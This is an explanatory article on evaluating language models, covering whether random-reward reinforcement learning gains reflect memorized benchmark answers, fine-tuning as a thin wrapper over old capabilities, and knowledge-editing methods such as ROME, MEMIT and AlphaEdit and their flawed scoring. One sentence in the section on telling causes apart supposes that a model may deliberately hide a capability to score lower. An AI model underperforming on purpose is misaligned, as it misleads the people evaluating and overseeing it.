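Wu and colleagues argue that the Qwen model's pretraining data included MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen completed none of the problems. If they are right, the random rewards helped the model recall memorized answers.

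To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones gave small, unstable gains at best. This supports their explanation, but the new problems differed from the old ones in other ways. They took five or ten steps and had answers such as 8586.00036544592, and training with correct rewards worked only when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. Random rewards might have failed because the problems were hard.

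Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, agree with Wu's. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, the Qwen model assigned rising probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but falling probability to the full text, problems included. Llama showed no such split. They traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. One weakness is that they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They were therefore comparing questions that improved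 with questions that did not, and the two groups could differ for reasons other than memory. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks, the score rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attributed this to format and to abilities the model already had.

Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination explains the gains. In one run, a Llama model previously trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before the training broke down. A smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model gained much less, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough. The Llama result does not show that the gains can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base and the stronger model.

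They propose instead that strong models suffer less from random rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards make the correct answers lose an expected n(G − n)/G from the push they should get. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also all the push that correct rewards would have given, so the formula can explain why a strong model loses little, but not why it improves.

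*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against a pure memory account. The study used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at successive points in its training. At the end of its main pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards added only 4.3. The next stage of the model's training used more selective data, some of it focused on particular tasks. Shortly after this stage began, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from this stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

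In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training prompts with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can hardly learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and coin tosses, so it must already have had most of the ability. Mao and colleagues accept that it may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

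*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts and models and treated clipping differently. Memorization probably accounts for a good part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain OLMo's gains on new problems. Whatever the cause, the score rose by 20 points or more, and there is little reason to think the model had become better at mathematics. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

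### A thin layer over old capabilities

All these researchers had to infer what their models could do before training. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models whose capabilities they had chosen. They built some by translating a program directly into weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

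They define a capability by what the model computes internally. A model has it if, for every input in some range, a simple linear readout can recover the right result from at least one layer. The range matters because a circuit can add 8-bit numbers without being able to add longer ones. Under this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its answers.

In their main experiment, a model that could count one letter, say *a*, had to learn to count another, say *b*. In some versions, every training string had more *b*s than *a*s by the same number, so the model could keep counting *a*s and add that number. This method gives perfect answers on such strings but wrong ones when the difference varies.

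Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely altered the original capability and usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. When they removed a few weights or neurons, the model went back to its old task. A linear readout could still recover the old answers, and a few steps of training on some of the original data restored the old behavior. A score can therefore fall as well as rise without a change in the capability.

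These were small models with simple tasks, although the researchers found similar results in language models trained on short children's stories. They also fine-tuned with much smaller weight changes per step than in pretraining, as developers usually do. Training for longer or with larger steps might change the models more.

### Training on the test items

In the extreme case, a model trains on the benchmark's own questions and answers. It can learn to link the wording of each question to its answer, and a large enough model can approach a perfect score this way without solving anything. If its mathematical ability then improved or declined, its score would stay the same. The realist definition requires a causal connection between ability and score, and for this model that connection is gone, whether it saw the questions in fine-tuning or in pretraining, where some experiments plant them.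 The benchmark may still measure ability in models that have never seen the questions.

Developers often look for leaked questions by searching the training data for matching text. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that this search misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from the benchmark. Wu and colleagues' completion test needs no access to the training data, but a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

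A model that recites a question may also be able to solve it. Shao and colleagues report that the Qwen model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems changed, which memorized answers cannot explain. But when the story around a problem changed, the model stopped using code. It seems to have both remembered some of the benchmark and had a real method that depended on problems being posed in a familiar way.

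### Telling the cases apart

The possible causes of a higher score lead to different expectations about further tests:

| What the training changed | New questions of the same kind | Same questions in a new format | Training needed | Original model, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gain remains | Gain remains | Often a lot | Rarely succeeds |
| Expression | Gain remains | Depends on the habit | Little | Often succeeds |
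| Familiarity with the format | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Little | Often succeeds |
| Memory of the questions | Gain disappears | Gain may remain | Little, for a small test | Succeeds only if it had met the questions before |

New questions are the best check for memorization, but they need to be as hard as the old ones, and Wu and colleagues' sums probably were not. They also need to break any coincidental pattern that the training could exploit. For example, new strings with the same fixed difference between the number of *a*s and the number of *b*s would not reveal that Jain and colleagues' model was counting the wrong letter.

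Changing the format can mislead if the model handles the new format badly, because a real gain would then disappear too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing older and newer models in both formats and comparing the gaps.

If a little training produces a large gain, the capability was probably there already. The Qwen model's use of code rose to about 90% within 15 steps under most of Shao and colleagues' rewards. But training counts as "a little" only in comparison with a model that lacks the capability. Mao and colleagues compared two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, by training both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since the training was identical, the difference must come from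 the copies themselves. Researchers use similar reasoning when they briefly retrain an unlearned model to see whether its knowledge returns.

The starting score is a poor guide to what a model can do. Two of Mao and colleagues' copies solved 3.5% of the problems at the start, but after training with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A model may also deliberately hide a capability, so that it scores lower than it could.

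Sampling the original model many times can show whether it sometimes solved a problem before fine-tuning. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a hypothetical case, training raises p, and therefore the expected single-attempt score, from 10% to 80%. The original model would have succeeded at least once in 16 attempts with probability 0.81, so the training mostly made an occasional success reliable. If p had started at 0.0001, the original model would almost never have succeeded in 16 attempts, and the same final score would suggest a new capability. This check is useless for four-choice questions, because random guessing finds the right option at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. It also cannot distinguish a solution from a memorized answer, so it works best on new problems.

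Researchers should also test the original model with its best prompt before crediting a gain to training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt and requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the Qwen model's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it up to the accuracy it already had without the standard chat template.

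On their newly generated sums, by contrast, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. That is good evidence of a new capability, though the original might have matched it with more attempts. The Llama model, trained the same way, never did better than the best of 16 attempts by its own original.

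## Rewriting single facts in a model's weights

Scores on a benchmark of factual knowledge should change when a model's beliefs about the tested facts change. To test this, researchers need to change the model's beliefs about chosen facts and little else, but fine-tuning usually changes more. Knowledge editing aims to be narrower. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" becomes (Space Needle, is in, Seattle), and an edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris. The attribute the edit should change is whether the model believes the fact. A model that believes a fact uses it wherever it is relevant, not only when a prompt asks for it in familiar words.

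### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a widely used method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To choose a layer to edit, they gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then put the recorded activations back one at a time. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came through the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately, so ROME edits one of those layers. A successful edit may not, however, show where the model stored the fact.

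The feed-forward part ends by multiplying a list of numbers, k, by a weight matrix, W, to give another list, v. Meng and colleagues interpret k as a key that identifies the subject and v as a value that carries facts about it, so that Wk = v. An edit then takes three steps:

1. **Compute the key.** The researchers put short random openings before the subject's name, run each text through the model, and average the numbers that reach W at the name's last token. The average is k\*.
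2. **Find a new value.** They leave the weights alone and search for a list of numbers, v\*, that makes "Paris" highly probable after "The Space Needle is in" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a," so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. **Change the matrix.** They replace W with a matrix W′ that turns k\* into v\*.

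The formula for the last step is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a summary of the keys that the layer normally receives, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals the intended output v\*. The change to the weights is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers times a single row, so it shifts every output along the same line, by an amount that depends on the key. For another key k, the shift is (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* times the shift for k\*. In an invented example where C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the shift, and one with the key (0, 1) receives none.

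The key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the relation. If "Space Needle" comes before the relation in the prompt, the model computes the same key whether the relation is the tower's location or its designer.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time in one layer. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands of facts together and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT finds the activation that layer 8 should produce. It then works upward from layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. The update to each layer's matrix is

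Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the gaps between their intended and current values, and C₀ represents the keys already in use. ROME makes the new value exactly right, whereas MEMIT allows small errors on the new facts to limit the damage to old ones. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J's top answer was the new one for 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another.

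Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a constraint. They multiply the update by a projection matrix P, which removes any part of it that would act on the keys K₀ of the facts to preserve:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In theory, then, the layer's output for those keys does not change. In practice, the researchers estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, which cannot cover everything a model knows. Because those keys use almost every direction at least slightly, the researchers also treat barely used directions as unused. *BetaEdit* (2026) shows that preserved knowledge leaks through this approximation and that the leaks lead to failure over long runs of edits. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) also points out that AlphaEdit constrains the update but not the key or the value. The key for "Chrome," for instance, includes features that it shares with other proper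 nouns.

### Efficacy, paraphrase and specificity

Meng, Bau and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert. Its three main tests compare the probabilities of the new and old objects. The table illustrates them with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. It also gives the share of prompts that GPT-2 XL passed before and after ROME.

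| Test | Example prompt | The model passes if | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | baseball is more probable | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | "What sport does Jordan play professionally?" | baseball is more probable | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | basketball is more probable | 78.1% | 75.4% |

Efficacy measures whether the edit changed the answer to the prompt it targeted. It is a weak manipulation check for belief, because ROME chooses its value to raise the probability of the new object after that same prompt (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). A high score mainly shows that the search succeeded, and many different changes to a model could produce the same score. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that MEMIT's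 search usually takes such large steps that the new values are far outside the model's normal range. When the steps were made smaller, with no other change, MEMIT outperformed a variant that other researchers had designed to stop the new object from appearing where it doesn't belong.

Paraphrasing the prompt is a convergent test that rules out an edit that works for only one wording. But a model would also pass if it had merely learned to answer "baseball" whenever Michael Jordan came up. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives an example of such a shortcut. The edited model tended to answer Y whether the edit was "X is Y" or "X is not Y," and whether the prompt was "X is" or "X is not." A model that had learned the meaning of the edit would have distinguished these cases.

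Edits can also be fragile. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 edits with prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. ROME succeeded on every edited prompt in both models, but its success rate on the two kinds of doubting prompt was between 3% and 41%. This evidence is only suggestive, since a person who believes something may also back down when challenged.

Specificity is a discriminant test that can detect a model that now answers "baseball" for everyone. Ordinary fine-tuning matched ROME's 100% efficacy on GPT-2 XL but scored only 40.4% on specificity. The result depends on which facts the test includes. On zsRE, an older set of questions, specificity means accuracy on a random unrelated fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that this score hardly differed between methods that CounterFact separated clearly. CounterFact changes the subject of the question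 but not the relation. When Ye and colleagues asked about other relations of the same subject, MEMIT's new object beat the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases, as one might expect if the key represents only the subject. An edit that does nothing would also preserve specificity, so the score means little without the other two.

All three tests only compare the probabilities of two objects, so a model can pass while giving both a low probability. After edits with MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, the new object was more probable than the old one on 65.4% of paraphrases. On average, its probability was only 12.2 percentage points higher.

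### Scoring with the answer in view

By 2025, many editing methods had near-perfect scores. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six of them to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, then asked the questions again the way ordinary question-answering tests do. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% reported in earlier papers.

The researchers scored each edit in both the old and the realistic way, on three models and three sets of questions. Under realistic scoring, average success fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on their own set, QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Since success also fell on zsRE and CounterFact, which were established sets, harder questions were not the main reason for the drop.

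The old scoring used teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model is given the correct answer up to each point and predicts only the next token. For a question x and a correct answer with tokens y₁ to yₘ, accuracy is the share of positions t at which the model's most probable token, given x and y₁ to yₜ₋₁, is yₜ. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen," with each name a single token, and the edited model's first choice is "Marie." The scorer marks that token wrong but then gives the model "Wilhelm," after which "Conrad" and "Röntgen" are easy to predict. The model scores two thirds, although in ordinary use it would have had to continue from "Marie" and would have named the wrong person.

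Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so the score leaves out whatever the model would have written next. Yang and colleagues separated these effects using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
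| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Supplying the correct tokens accounts for 8 to 14 points in the first three columns, and cutting the answer to the right length accounts for 18 to 23. Both require the correct answer, which isn't available in ordinary use. WISE and GRACE, which store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged, lost the most, although the old scores of all five methods were similar.

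These results show how an edit and its test can share a measurement pathway. ROME and MEMIT search for a value that raises the probability of the new answer after a given prompt. If the answer has several tokens, the search raises the probability of each one given the correct tokens before it, as Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. The old efficacy test used the same prompt, supplied the same tokens and stopped at the same point. An edit could therefore do well by changing how the model behaves in this setup, whether or not it changed the model's belief. Woodward's conditions rule out this kind of bypass. Paraphrasing the prompt leaves the rest of the pathway unchanged.

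Teacher forcing cannot explain every inflated score. Park and Jo find that 20,534 of CounterFact's 20,877 new objects are a single token in Llama 3's tokenizer, so teacher forcing has no earlier tokens to supply for them. ROME's success on CounterFact with Llama-3-8b still fell from 99.9% to 87.7% under realistic scoring, so most of that fall must come from the instruction, the judge or the stopping point.

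The realistic score doesn't measure belief alone either. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over, and the judge's instructions count a repeated answer as incorrect. Such repetition is a real fault in a product, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The 38.5% is therefore better evidence of how often an edit produces a usable answer than of how often it changes a belief.

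### Results from 2026

Teacher forcing is still in use. *KLOD* (2026), for example, scores its new editing method that way. *CRANE* (2026) shows how misleading this can be for a model that reasons before it answers. In one case, researchers edited a model to change its answer about a pictured building. The edit counted as a success under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it identified the real building in its reasoning, rejected the edited fact and gave the original answer.

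Ye and colleagues found that edits can also score higher on a realistic test. They asked chat models questions that built on the edited fact, in an ordinary conversation where the models could reason step by step. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact, and Qwen3.5-9B's average rose from 6.4 before editing with ROME to 65.8 after. Most answers were either fully right or fully wrong.

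A researcher may need to edit hundreds or thousands of facts to change a model's score on a whole benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that, under realistic scoring, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in sequence. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's scores at 2,000 edits and then tested more edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

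| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares two objects, so a model choosing between them at random would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

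Other methods can handle more edits. *BetaEdit* adds a penalty for leaks and keeps its editing performance up to 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests UltraEdit and RLEdit on up to 20,000 edits and attributes their stability to normalizing each update, because removing that step makes performance collapse. Long runs of edits can also damage a model's general abilities, which efficacy does not measure.

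Suresh and Hariharan found that even at 2,000 edits, the edited models wrote incoherent text, although their efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores matched those in the original paper. Part of the cause was a fault in the published code for generating text. Working around it seemed to fix the unedited models' writing but not the edited models', and the researchers could not establish whether the remaining damage came from the software or the edits.

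## Whether an edit reaches related facts and spares unrelated ones

After an edit that moves Lionel Messi to another team, a model should also change its answer about which league he plays in, but still give the same birthplace. Efficacy and paraphrase scores cover only the edited fact, and CounterFact's specificity score covers the same relation for other subjects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test the facts around an edit. They define an edit's ripple effect as all the facts that a model needs to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit, and its severity as the number of those facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it changes the country of the Colosseum and many other facts, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes fewer.

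An edit that leaves dependent facts unchanged has probably not changed the model's factual knowledge, so the score on a valid benchmark of that knowledge need not change.

### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their six criteria with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince. | Convergent |
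| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. | Convergent |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe. | Convergent |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe. | Convergent |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. | Discriminant |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before. | Discriminant |

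The question for Compositionality II never mentions Prince, so the model has to work out who founded the label before it can use the edited fact.

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the distinction between convergent and discriminant tests in 1959, with a design called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. Two measures of one trait should agree even if the methods differ, and they should agree better than measures of different traits that share a method. Otherwise the scores may mostly reflect the method. In an editing experiment, the traits are facts and the methods are ways of asking about them.

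The alias test comes closest to this design, since it tests the same fact under another name. Logical generalization and composition test other facts, so they are convergent tests only if those facts depend on the edited one. Cohen and colleagues wrote these dependencies by hand as rules for 54 relations, which amount to a small nomological network. Campbell and Fiske called for more than one method, but all six tests use the same one. The model completes a sentence built from a template, and the scorer looks for the answer in the next 20 tokens.

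RippleEdits has 4,000 edits. Half are true facts recently added to Wikidata, an online knowledge base, and the rest are false facts about random or popular subjects. Each edit has an average of about 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit.

MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2023), tests dependent facts with questions that take two to four steps to answer. For example, after an edit that makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a model should answer "British" when asked for the citizenship of the author of *Misery*. Yao and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "portability" for how well a model applies an edited fact to questions that depend on it but don't restate it.

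### Results from 2023 and 2024

Cohen and colleagues edited models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. Accuracy averaged over the criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. It was higher on aliases, at least 86.8% in every setting. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on four harder criteria.

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
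| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

An unedited model would score 100% on relation specificity, because the researchers kept only questions it had answered correctly. ROME scored 37.6%, so after an edit the model typically answered about 62% of the questions about the subject's other properties incorrectly. On CounterFact, ROME had lowered the same model's specificity by less than three points. Relation specificity is harder because its questions, like those in Ye and colleagues' test of MEMIT, are about the edited subject.

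Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This method beat ROME by more than 10 points on average with GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points with LLaMA (7 billion). It serves as a positive control. LLaMA could evidently draw many of the required conclusions when the prompt stated the new fact, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain all of ROME's failures.

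*RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the same methods on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits (MQuAKE-CF) and on RippleEdits. It also tested prompts that added five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | ROME | MEMIT | New fact in the prompt | New fact and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MQuAKE-CF | 18.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-J, RippleEdits | 48.4% | 50.2% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
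| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE-CF | 12.2% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 87.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits | 68.7% | 59.3% | 82.0% | 89.8% |

The advantage of prompting did not hold for GPT-J on RippleEdits. Cohen and colleagues had left GPT-J out of their own prompting results because they could test too few of its edits. Vicuna's results on MQuAKE-CF show that a score can depend heavily on reasoning. Even with the new fact in the prompt, Vicuna failed four in five questions, and adding worked examples removed most of those failures. However, the examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they may have taught the model the form of the questions as well as how to reason.

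### Newer methods and models

AlphaEdit has not solved the problem. Park and colleagues tested it and MEMIT on 100 single edits from the Popular subset of RippleEdits, but they do not say which model they used for this test.

| Criterion | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Compositionality I | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Compositionality II | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subject aliasing | 100.0% | 13.1% |
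| Preservation | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| Relation specificity | 59.7% | 22.0% |

Some of these figures are doubtful. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is far below the 75.7% it scored with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The zeros for Compositionality II may arise because these methods attach the new fact to the subject's name, which the question leaves out. But ROME and MEMIT had scored nearly 40% on that criterion with GPT-2 XL, so the test could also be faulty. The low figure for logical generalization is more reliable, because Dong and colleagues obtained almost the same one for MEMIT, 18.6%.

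Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured propagation and disturbance separately. For each edit they assembled one set of facts that should change and another that should stay, then calculated:

propagation rate = facts with the correct new answer / facts that should change

disturbance rate = facts right before the edit and wrong after it / facts that should stay

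They applied five methods to GPT-J, an old model from 2021.

| Method | Propagation | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, an edit was slightly more likely to spoil a fact that should have stayed the same than to update one that should have changed. The disturbance rate understates the damage because its denominator includes facts that GPT-J never knew and so could not lose. ROME's 65.9% is close to the loss of about 62% in Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL. The propagation rates are much higher than most earlier scores, but Huang and colleagues built their own sets of related facts, so the figures are not directly comparable.

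AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts of the five methods, although it is designed to preserve them. It protects keys drawn from a general sample, but many of the facts that should stay unchanged here are about the edited subject. Huang and colleagues also found more disturbance where the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the edited key or tightly clustered. They treat these patterns as correlations because they did not vary the closeness themselves.

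*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. It used MQuAKE-CF and a new set, FictBio, with realistic changes such as a company appointing a new chief executive. The new people in FictBio are fictional, so the model has no earlier beliefs about them. The table gives results for answers without step-by-step reasoning.

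| Method | FictBio: edited facts recalled | FictBio: dependent questions | MQuAKE-CF: edited facts recalled | MQuAKE-CF: dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 3.0% | 78.0% | 11.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 3.6% | 93.2% | 12.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 4.3% | 97.6% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 23.7% |

Poor recall explains some of AlphaEdit's failures, but not all of them. When Gao and colleagues reworded the direct questions, recall fell to 63.2% on FictBio and 72.0% on MQuAKE-CF. If every MQuAKE-CF question needed four edited facts, and the model used each with an independent probability of 0.72, it would answer 0.72⁴, or 27%, of the questions correctly. It actually answered 17.6% correctly, even though many of the questions needed fewer than four edited facts.

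The edits still failed when the model could reason before answering. AlphaEdit's recall on FictBio dropped to 17.5% and its score on dependent questions to 3.6%. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues edited Qwen3.5-9B with ROME and let it reason, its answers to dependent questions agreed well with the new fact. The studies used different models and questions, and Gao and colleagues edited all the facts together.

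Editing damaged neighboring facts less in Qwen3-32B than in GPT-J. Park and Jo point out that a score for preserved facts means little without the score before editing. After AlphaEdit, Qwen3-32B's score on neighboring facts fell from 97.0% to 85.9% on FictBio, a loss of about 11 points, and from 96.5% to 76.1% on MQuAKE-CF, a loss of about 20 points.

Some newer methods score higher on RippleEdits because they edit the related facts as well. ChainEdit uses logical rules to derive the consequences of an edit and writes those into the model too. With this addition, MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. Huang and colleagues' own method also edits related facts directly. This may be useful to someone updating a model, but it turns a convergent test into another test of efficacy, because a high score no longer shows that the original edit spread to related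 facts on its own. To test that, researchers would need to leave some consequences out of the editing and test those.

### Why propagation fails

An edit's failure to reach related facts has three main explanations. The edit may have changed the model's response to certain prompts without changing its belief. The related questions may also measure something else, such as two-step reasoning. Or the model's knowledge may lack the logical links that the test assumes.

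Gao and colleagues' FictBio results are strong evidence that weight edits often change only a response. After fine-tuning only on direct questions about the new facts, Qwen3-32B answered 86.5% of the dependent questions correctly, compared with 4.3% after AlphaEdit. The model and the questions were the same, so Qwen3-32B must have had most of the reasoning ability and links it needed. Its written reasoning on counterfactual edits also suggests that it did not treat them as true. In one case, a model trained to accept a new fact recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then called this fictional and returned to its earlier answer.

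Cohen and colleagues' analysis of errors complicates this account. If an edit changes only one response, the model should still give its old answers to dependent questions. But in 200 failures after ROME edits, LLaMA gave the old answer in only 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, with words such as "unknown," and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. The 20.5% is somewhat low if, as is probable, the sample includes discriminant questions, since the old answer to those is correct and would not count as a failure. Even so, the edits seem to have disrupted the model's knowledge of the subject without installing a new belief. The refusals also show that the scores depend partly on willingness to answer. GPT-3, with the new fact in its prompt, declined to answer in 49% of the logical generalization responses examined, against 28% for LLaMA.

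Vicuna's gain from worked examples suggests that difficulty with two-step reasoning matters more in weaker models. Dong and colleagues looked for this difficulty by changing the questions. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, and combined the two kinds of composition into one score.

| Questions | Logical generalization | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original RippleEdits questions | 19.3% | 33.2% |
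| Only questions whose linking facts the model knows | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| Linking facts stated in the prompt | 33.1% | 68.4% |

The linking fact for Prince's siblings would be Carminowe's profession. The scores barely changed when Dong and colleagues kept only questions whose linking facts the model knew, so ignorance of those facts had little effect. Stating the facts in the prompt doubled the composition score. This may mean that the model could combine two facts but had trouble retrieving the second one. It may also mean that the model copied the answer, because a prompt that gives Carminowe's profession contains it. Giving the same prompt to the unedited model would show how much of the gain is copying.

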